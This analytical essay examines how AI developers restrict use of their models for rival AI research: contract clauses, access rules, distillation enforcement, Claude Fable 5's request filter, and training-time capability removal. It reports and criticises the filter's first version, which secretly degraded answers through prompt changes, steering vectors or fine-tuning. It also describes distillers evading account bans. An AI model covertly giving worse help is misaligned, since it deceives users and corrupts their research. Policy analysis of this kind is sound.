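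The results can also overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques could make catastrophic misuse easier, though it treats this as an open empirical question. It recommends that alignment papers briefly assess such risks. Because the paper is about misuse rather than the pace of research, it supports the overlap only indirectly.

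A broad definition of AI capability research would probably hurt people outside the AI companies first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier development, critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* adds that some researchers expected the model's abilities to become harder to evaluate. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world for his own work.

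These reactions came within days of the release, and many were about Anthropic's soon-dropped plan to hide the weakening from users. They are evidence that people were worried, but they don't establish that any research was lost. The arithmetic still seems to me to support the underlying concern.

If a rule binds only people outside the AI developer, it slows their safety research but not the developer's capability research. A broad definition of capability research could then worsen the balance between safety and capability work that it was meant to improve.

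If the rule also binds the developer, safety and capability research both slow down, and whichever gains more from AI slows down more. Little data exists on which that is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies compare productivity gains across their teams, for example between safety and pretraining.

An exemption for safety research would bring back the problem of verifying purpose. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) proposes a standard research-use addendum to AI companies' terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This could help the university, since an institution would vouch for the project. It would help independent researchers less, and the overseers would have to judge whether a project accelerates AI, which ethics boards do not usually do.

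### How much a narrow line slows research

Suppose AI makes 60% of research work 5 times faster. By Amdahl's law, work that once took 100 days now takes 40 + 60/5 = 52 days, an overall speedup of about 1.92 times. If a narrow rule bars AI from a tenth of all the work, such as building training infrastructure, AI still speeds up half of the work. The same work then takes 50 + 50/5 = 60 days, an overall speedup of about 1.67 times.

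More generally, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and a rule removes AI from a share x of all the work, the time needed, as a fraction of the original, is

1 − p + p/s + x(1 − 1/s).

With the numbers above, this is 0.52 + 0.8x. To halve the gain in speed, x would have to be about 0.2, a third of all the work that AI helps with. The effect on AI progress would be even smaller. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with compute unchanged, the narrow rule would reduce the speedup in progress from about 1.43 to about 1.32.

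The rule has even less effect if it only moves the restricted work to a weaker model. If that model makes the restricted tenth 3 times as fast instead of 5, the total is about 53 days, and the work as a whole is 1.88 times as fast.

If a broad rule removed AI from half of all the work, the work overall would run only about 1.09 times as fast as without AI. But much of that half would be database fixes, charts and other ordinary programming, so the rule would also restrict many people who have nothing to do with frontier models. A narrow rule would spare most of these people but leave most of the acceleration in place.

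Publishing the boundary can also lead a company to restrict more coding. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly.

Defenders of a narrow line can reply that some steps matter much more than their share of the work suggests. The calculation assumes that people can take over the restricted tenth at the old speed, but a team may not have the right specialists. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If a team without such people needs three times as long for the restricted tenth, the total rises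 to 80 days and the speedup falls to 1.25. If the team cannot do that part at all, faster work elsewhere won't produce a frontier model. Mistakes in these steps can also cause a training run to fail, which can waste weeks of time on thousands of chips.

This reply is more convincing for newcomers than for established rivals, which already employ such specialists. It also assumes that models are good enough at the restricted steps for their help to matter. OpenAI's agents, for example, still fail at most tasks that involve writing code to serve models. If they are similarly weak at training infrastructure, refusing to help with it does little to slow a rival for now. A narrow restriction would protect more as models improve at those steps, but the improved models would probably also speed up the unrestricted work.

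## Contract terms and rules on who gets access

Contractual use restrictions and access rules partly avoid the problem of classifying code because they mostly depend on who the customer is and what the customer is building. A developer can write them without looking at any requests. Enforcing them is harder because the developer has to find out who is really using its model.

### What the contracts forbid

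OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid business customers from using their services to build competing models. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. An API is the interface through which a customer's programs call a model. OpenAI's business terms still contained the ban in June 2026. The information on Google's penalties comes from a May 2026 record by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks terms of service.

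| Company | What customers may not do | Exceptions | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service to build a competing product or service, which includes training competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | Suspension or termination; damages of at most 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits |
| OpenAI | Use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Models that sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute them; customizing OpenAI's own models | Suspension or termination; damages can include lost profits, with a cap of 12 months' payments that does not apply to willful misconduct |
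| Google | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None in the clause | Google may stop the service, even while it is still investigating |

All three clauses cover more than distillation. If a rival's engineers use Claude to write training infrastructure, they break Anthropic's rule even if none of Claude's answers end up in the training data. OpenAI's clause applies only to "Output", which OpenAI defines to cover everything the model returns, including code.

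The clauses are less clear about what counts as competing, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines it. The start-up that trains a search reranker would probably fall under OpenAI's exception for models that sort data, as long as it uses the reranker only internally. If it sold the reranker, it would lose the exception and have to argue that its product doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells.

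Because damages are limited, the main penalty is losing access. The most obvious harm from a competing model is lost business, and Anthropic's terms rule out compensation for that. A customer who paid $1 million in fees over the past year would owe Anthropic at most $1 million under the contract, however valuable the competing model became. Anthropic and OpenAI can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to stop, but this only works against a company the court has power over.

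### What the clauses do to the pace of research

The companies wrote these clauses to protect their business. According to a passage attributed to Anthropic in a Hacker News thread, customers who train competing models on Claude's output use Anthropic's investment to build "direct competitors to our service". The clauses don't mention the pace of AI progress, and they leave out a lot of work that affects it. For example, a university that publishes a better training method is not competing with anyone's product, even if every developer then adopts the method. Anthropic may also approve a competitor's use for commercial reasons, regardless of the effect on the pace of research.

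How much the clauses slow the rivals they cover depends on what those rivals can use instead. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI helps with 60% of research work and the best model makes that part 5 times faster, cutting 100 days of work to 52. A rival whose own model makes the same part 4 times faster needs 40 + 60/4 = 55 days, only about 6% more. A company with no good model of its own and no substitute would need the full 100 days. The clauses slow the companies closest to the frontier the least, and open-weight models reduce the effect on the others by giving them a substitute.

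They do nothing to slow the company that wrote them, which remains free to use its own model to build the next one.

This asymmetry also raises an objection under competition law, which prohibits monopolizing a market in the US and abusing a dominant position in the EU. A company with a leading coding model could be using its strength in one market to keep rivals out of another, by selling them a tool they need but forbidding them to use it to compete. A newcomer can't escape the restriction by switching among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three have similar clauses.

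The usual reply is that companies may generally choose whom they deal with. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court stressed that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. EU courts have generally required a dominant company to supply a competitor only when the competitor cannot do without the product. Developers can add that they would invest less if customers could use their models to copy them. This reply looks strong while several companies sell good coding models, but it would weaken if one model got so far ahead that nobody could compete without it. A developer would also struggle to defend the current clauses on safety grounds, because the clauses restrict competitors whether or not the competitors' work is dangerous.

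### Regions, identity checks and vetted users

Access rules determine who may become a customer. OpenAI bars use outside its supported countries and by anyone on US government lists of restricted parties. Google also limits access by region. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names China, Russia and Iran among the countries the company does not serve. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would also exclude companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in such countries.

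A rule based on who owns the customer bars foreign subsidiaries that could otherwise sign up as local businesses. But to enforce it, the developer has to find out who the owner is. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax and sold access to American models.

Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate when it asks them to verify their identity and how they use the service. It can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an excluded country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. This puts little burden on ordinary customers, but Anthropic checks only after it has reason to be suspicious.

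Vetted-access programs offer approved users capabilities that others don't get. Organizations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Other customers get Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Enterprise customers outside the cyber program can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. None of these programs vets users for AI research.

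Anthropic's experience in biology suggests a reason to want a trusted-user program for AI research, where a user's intent is just as hard to recognize. In two cases, Anthropic found researchers using Claude on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably recognize intent in such work, and that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities.

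Choosing users by the usual credentials would select the people most able to accelerate AI, and the company checking those credentials would be deciding which of its competitors may do research. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, raises questions about who sets the criteria for existing programs, whether those criteria are public, and what rejected applicants can do about a decision. These concerns would be more serious if the company controlling access sold a product that competed with an applicant's.

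Anthropic tried a restriction that requires no vetting with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. During training, it limited the models' gains in some skills that could accelerate AI development, such as optimizing chip-level code and improving language model architectures. Help Net Security reports that the models perform about as well in these areas as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic says agentic coding did not suffer. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so vetted users face the same limits.

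### Enforcement against distillation

Disputes over distillation have become the main public test of whether developers can enforce their terms and regional rules. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

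The reported scale grew in June, when Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 28.8 million exchanges for distillation between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also made accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

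Some of the companies accused of distillation apparently also used Claude to write research code. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments, build infrastructure for model development and study new architectures. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software. If these accounts are right, companies that the rules exclude have used Claude for the kind of coding that accelerates AI research. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time it saved them.

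Finding such accounts requires connecting them to one another. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, puts the number of accounts in the spring Alibaba campaign at more than 25,000. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to about 26 per account per day, which would not stand out for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity in account metadata, uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organization so it can act against them all together.

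Bans alone did not stop the largest campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The threat of a ban deters determined rule-breakers least, because a company that already uses false identities loses only some accounts. Unclear terms may also lead a law-abiding start-up to give up a legitimate project.

Intermediaries make the problem worse because the developer sees the reseller's account, not the person using it. Uren describes a large gray market that sells access to people in China, including students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers keep the conversations and sell them to AI companies. Even if distillers were shut out, the other customers' money would keep the market going. In July, Uren predicted the market would adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban.

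Government penalties have been limited too. Uren reports that the US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. It did blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary in November, but Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the stated reason was the risk of diverting chips. Export law may not cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

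Later evidence suggests that Uren was too pessimistic about technical defenses. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a person familiar with Z.AI (also called Zhipu) as saying that better safeguards against distillation helped delay its next flagship model, and reports that they also slowed Moonshot. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that such safeguards mainly affect post-training, and therefore updates to existing models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%.

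However, these results provide little evidence that contract terms work. The terms give Anthropic the right to cut off a customer, but much of the improvement seems to come from making Claude's answers less useful as training data, for example by summarizing its reasoning. That doesn't prevent a hidden customer from using Claude to fix a training program, since the customer only needs working code. Stronger defenses on one model can also push users to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

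The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute much of this. Moonshot attributes the performance of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies distill Chinese models themselves. It also pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases. Others consider the complaints hypocritical because, as Computer Weekly notes, American developers are accused of training on other people's data without permission.

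The charge of hypocrisy doesn't bear on whether the distillation happened, but the lack of public evidence does weaken the case that it did. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later. The advisory also says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which had been publicly available for less than three weeks when K3 came out on July 16. That is possible if Moonshot used the data late in post-training, but the short window makes it harder to attribute most of K3's ability to Fable. The broad claim of large-scale unauthorized use still looks credible because two American developers and three agencies have made it, but the effect of that use on any particular model is much less certain.

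### The June 2026 order on foreign access

The US government imposed a different kind of access rule on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the reasons were national security and a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The order was not about AI research, but it is an example of a rule that requires a developer to sort users by nationality.

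Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that day. GovConWire reports that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic can't determine a person's citizenship from a billing address or a connection's location, and one American business account may serve employees from many countries. The business may also have built the model into a product for its own customers, who don't deal with Anthropic directly.

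The order ended after 18 days. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement in a letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models.

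The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls might allow a future order to exempt American users, but would require much more intrusive identity checks. They would still be a poor way to slow AI research. The June order covered some of Anthropic's own staff, whom the company's terms of service do not cover, but it selected them by citizenship. Under a rule like this, a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic would lose access while an American colleague could keep using the model to build its successor.

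## Filtering requests for help with frontier model development

A request filter checks what a customer asks for, so it can work even when the developer doesn't know who the customer is, such as when the requests come through a shell company. The main example is the filter for frontier model development in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. The model also has filters for cybersecurity, biology and distillation.

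Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (2026) takes the reason for this filter from section 6.1 of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also worries about the overall pace of AI development, but says it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Anthropic's terms already ban using Claude to build competing models, and the company argues that a filter also affects the people most willing to break those terms. Because this reasoning is about outsiders, it gives Anthropic no reason to restrict its own use of the model.

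### The hidden version and its reversal

In the first version, Fable 5 still answered a flagged request, but Anthropic's system made the answer worse without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which gives three examples of how the system could do this.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. For example, the system could add an instruction to keep the answer general, while the user sees only what they typed.

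A steering vector acts inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction v in these numbers that goes with a certain behavior, for example by comparing the numbers behind detailed answers with those behind vague ones. If h is the model's original list, the system replaces it with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets how strongly the change pushes the model toward that behavior.

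Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one common form, a large matrix of parameters W becomes W + BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while A and B together might hold 160,000. A company can therefore use a weaker variant of the model for some requests without storing a second full model.

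Anthropic estimated that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations could still be affected heavily. If every organization sent the same number of requests and all the affected ones came from 0.1% of organizations, the system would weaken 30% of the answers those organizations received. AI companies probably send far more requests than average, so the real share would be lower.

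Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that they expected a tool to either do what they asked or openly refuse. Willison believed that Anthropic had never announced silent interventions before, and objected to a model that corrupts its replies to slow research that might conflict with the company's goals. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and called the hidden filter the damaging part.

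Secretly weakening a model's help is especially harmful in research. When a small training run goes badly, the team already has to work out whether the idea, a bug or chance is to blame. If Claude had helped with the code, the team would also have to consider whether Anthropic had deliberately made the code worse. Customers whose requests were never flagged had the same problem, because they couldn't know they hadn't been flagged. The damage to trust could therefore extend far beyond 0.03% of traffic.

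Anthropic gave in within two days. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its previous flagship. It had chosen a hidden filter because it could release one quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). On June 12, a day after the reversal, the US government's order on foreign access took Fable 5 offline, so the visible filter can't have had much use before July.

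The 0.03% estimate applies only to the hidden version of the filter. Anthropic rewrote the system card's section on the filter on June 11, and the new text contains no traffic estimate. The visible filter probably flags more, because the revised card says Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would improve precision later. Interconnects quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers every kind of filter and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it can't be used to calculate how often the filter for AI development acts.

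### How the filter works

The fullest public description of this filtering is Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1. Classifiers check each request along with everything else the model reads, so content the user didn't type can cause a block.

Anthropic has revealed more about how it detects cybersecurity requests than about how it detects requests for help with AI development. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. This saves computing power if the second check uses more of it than the probe does. Anthropic may use a similar design for AI development requests, but the help page doesn't explain how that classifier works.

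The help page describes the restricted work as a narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure for training across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing kernels (chip-level code) for certain non-standard chips. The system card gave similar examples, but it included pretraining pipelines and did not mention kernels. Both lists are only examples, so pretraining pipelines may still be restricted. Kernels for ordinary graphics chips seem to be allowed, which would spare many programmers who do not work on frontier models.

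The response to a flagged request depends on how the customer uses Claude. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the system reruns the request on an Opus model, and the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same request may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the request.

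When Claude refuses a request sent through its API, the program receives the refusal and a category indicating the reason. No other model answers unless the programmer has arranged for it, so an agent working overnight may stop.

It is less clear which Opus model answers. In June, it was Opus 4.8, then the most recent. The help page now lists Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but doesn't specify a model for AI development.

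It is also unclear how much of this still applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Help Net Security describes the model's blocks for cybersecurity and biology but does not mention one for AI development. It reports that the safeguards check for patterns of misuse across several requests, which could in principle help detect large projects whose parts look ordinary individually. The clearest change for AI development is that Anthropic limited some of the model's research skills during training, though the filter may also still be in place.

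### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Restricted requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 ask for help with frontier model development. The filter flags 300 requests, including 90 of those 100, so the other 210 flags are false alarms. These numbers are invented, except that the flag rate matches Anthropic's 0.03%.

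| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model development | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 210 | 999,690 | 999,900 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

This filter finds 90% of its targets and wrongly flags only 0.021% of other requests, yet 210 of its 300 flags, or 70%, are wrong. In general, if π is the share of requests that are real targets, s the share of targets that the filter catches and f the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, then

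share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

For 90% of the flags to be correct, the filter could make only 10 false flags in the million, so f would have to be about 21 times lower. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how common the targets are. With 1,000 targets instead of 100, the same filter would catch 900 and still wrongly flag about 210, so 81% of its flags would be correct.

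Anthropic has published no error rate that shows which case is closer to the truth. Its help page states that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, but gives no numbers. If "false positive rate" has its usual meaning, it refers to f, which can be very low even when most flags are wrong. An outsider would also need to know how many requests the filter flags and how many real targets it misses.

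There is better evidence on other filters than on the one for AI development. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists sections on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests and resist attack, but none on the AI development filter. Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, but gives no separate figure for AI development. The drop could mean that the filters make fewer mistaken blocks or that they miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before.

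The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the filter handles the flagged request. Under the hidden version, 210 people in the example would have received worse answers without knowing it. Under the visible version, they know their request was flagged, get an answer from a good model, and can rephrase the request. Wrong flags are therefore more tolerable with a visible filter. There will also be more of them, because people can test the filter to find its limits and Anthropic has to draw the boundary more widely to compensate.

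Anthropic also tries to make such testing expensive. It charges for requests that the AI development filter blocks before Claude has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, input to Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) at launch. At that price, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1. This charge would bother a student whose request was wrongly flagged more than it would deter a company with a large research budget.

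Missed requests are less serious here than in biology, because help with AI research mostly adds up over many requests. A filter that catches 90% of these requests still prevents much of the acceleration. People who deliberately disguise their work will probably get more past the filter than ordinary users do.

### What fallback takes away

A flagged customer still gets help from another AI model, so they lose only the difference between that model and Fable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) indicates how large such a difference can be. In this pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they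 were about 1.8 times as fast.

Suppose a project would take 100 hours with Fable, and the filter falls back to a model with this disadvantage for a tenth of the work. Those 10 hours become 18, which delays the project by 8%. If the filter instead blocked all AI help for that tenth, and the work then took five times as long, the 10 hours would become 50 and the delay would be 40%.

The real delay from fallback is probably smaller still. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its disadvantage should be smaller. METR's task is also outside the filter's published examples, even though it is plainly AI engineering, which suggests that a narrow filter does not block a lot of useful research help. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. The pilot covered one task of at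 most eight hours, so fallback could cause more delay on projects that take weeks.

The difference also changes with each new model. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in the research skills that the company limited, so falling back from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would remove almost no capability in those skills. Falling back to Opus 4.8 might remove more, but the customer could avoid that by choosing Opus 5.5 directly, unless that model has its own filter.

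Customers can also go to another company. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a filter for AI development requests, although both forbid customers to build competing models. As long as neither has one, a flagged customer loses only the difference between Fable and the best unfiltered model they can use. Refusing outright would not change this for a customer willing to switch. It would mostly make things worse for customers flagged by mistake, which is a good reason to prefer fallback.

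### Is the filter about safety or competition?

Anthropic would benefit from slowing its rivals whether or not this made anyone safer. A heading in the system card refers to the first version of the filter as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic replies that it worries about developers with weaker safeguards, and that the filter only enforces a rule customers have already accepted.

This reply would be more convincing if developers with strong safeguards could get an exemption, but the filter applies to the kind of work regardless of the company's precautions. Anthropic makes exceptions for vetted users in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but not in AI research. A defender could answer that Anthropic has no reliable way to inspect another company's safeguards, and that asking rivals to let Anthropic inspect them would create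 a competition problem.

The training limits in Fable 5.2 make the product worse for every customer, which is some evidence that Anthropic is not acting only out of self-interest. But the limits don't necessarily restrict Anthropic's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety framework. This is a guess, and the released model would be just as weak if Anthropic had wanted to avoid helping others with AI research.

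The filter can be useful even if Anthropic acts out of self-interest, because losing access to the best model has the same effect on a less careful developer whatever the motive. But self-interest gives outsiders a reason to distrust Anthropic's decisions about what to block, since the company can gain by blocking more of its rivals' work and no one outside it checks how it decides.

Academics have a different complaint, which is that the filter can affect their work even when it works correctly. Anthropic says it should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and this may well be true, but the published list includes training models across many machines. If the filter flagged requests from a university group that studies this topic, it would be working correctly, even if the group could never afford to train a frontier model, so better precision would not solve the problem. The group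 still gets an answer from Opus, which makes the harm much smaller than a refusal would.

Filters also make models harder to evaluate. In DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, independent testers had to decide what to do when Fable 5 would not answer. Suppose Fable would average a score of F on all the questions, the fallback model O, and the filter flags a share q of them. If the flagged questions are about as hard as the others, a test with fallback gives

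(1 − q)F + qO,

which measures the service that customers receive and not the model itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still got the highest score yet, 53%. On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 64.9 with fallback, only 3.5% above Opus 4.8. Where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately, Fable 5's standing dropped significantly.

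These results cover all of Fable's filters, and questions on biology or chemistry may account for many of the refusals. The problem would be worse in a test consisting only of frontier development tasks, because q could be close to 1. The test would then mostly measure Opus, and outsiders would learn little about how much Fable can accelerate AI research.

### Removing the ability in training

A filter is meant to control who can use a model's abilities, but it leaves those abilities intact. A developer can instead try to build a model that lacks them.

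The simplest method is to remove certain material from the training data. Unlike a filter, which anyone running the model on their own computers can leave out, this can still work after a company publishes the model's parameters. But the model's general coding and reasoning skills may make up for some of what it did not learn.

Anthropic has tried a version of this in cybersecurity. It kept such tasks out of Opus 5's training, according to DeepLearning.AI, but it still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so it evidently doesn't trust leaving those tasks out to be enough to make the model safe.

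Removing data also produces a model with a fixed set of abilities. If a company wants one version with advanced virology for trusted laboratories and another without it for everyone else, it has to train two models, which is very expensive at the frontier. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method for avoiding this, called GRAM, which was developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM gives the model a separate, removable group of artificial neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject.

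Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting text. Under GRAM, what the training adjusts depends on the subject. Let θ be the general parameters, φ the parameters of the virology module, L the prediction error and η the size of each adjustment. On ordinary text, training updates the general parameters as usual:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

On virology text, the model may use its general knowledge to make predictions, but θ stays fixed and only the module learns:

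φ ← φ − η∇L(φ).

Knowledge of virology therefore collects in φ. The developer can later delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it for trusted users. With four subjects that can each be on or off, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

The researchers first trained a small model on children's stories and showed that they could make it "forget" any chosen topic. They then trained a larger model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never having trained on that subject, and did not reduce general performance. With GRAM, restoring the lost knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful data was about as hard as with data filtering, whereas a method that made the model "unlearn" a subject after training was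 easy to reverse. The results held for seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module on and off grew with size.

GRAM is promising for well-defined subjects, but it is far from a working safeguard. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The researchers measured how well models predicted text, not whether people could use them for real tasks. They also warn that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

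AI research looks like one of those abilities. Someone has to label the training text before a module can learn from it, and text that is hard to filter would also be hard to label. A textbook chapter on matrix multiplication or a program that moves data between machines could be labeled either way. In the experiments, the little-used programming language was the closest thing to AI research, but it is much easier to separate because few other programs depend on it. AI research depends on ordinary programming, mathematics and debugging. If a developer removed enough of these skills to prevent AI research, few programmers would want the model.

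Deleting a module removes what the model has learned, but a customer can still supply the missing knowledge by giving it public papers. If the model is still a strong general programmer, it may be able to work out the rest from a paper on sparse attention and a folder of training code. Biology has this problem too, but a biologist also needs materials and laboratory skills that no paper can supply. AI research happens largely on computers, so a coding agent can try an idea, see what fails and learn from the error within the same session.

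Removal could still work for narrow skills that depend on extensive practice or unpublished know-how. Writing very fast kernels for an unusual chip may be one such skill, since there are few public examples. The training limits in Fable 5.2 seem to follow this approach, but no one outside the company has published a test of how much limiting these skills affected agentic coding.

Even a clean separation would have a limited effect. If other developers use AI as Anthropic does, mainly to help with engineering work, most of the acceleration comes from general coding ability, which Anthropic left in place so that customers would still want the model.

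## What company thresholds for AI research say and what crossing one triggers

A frontier safety framework, unlike contract terms and request filters, can restrict the company that wrote it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. Several of them treat the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, so their frameworks could in principle stop them from using a model to speed up their own work.

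### How a framework works

A framework pairs each capability threshold with a test of whether a model has reached it and with the safeguards that the company says it will then have in place.

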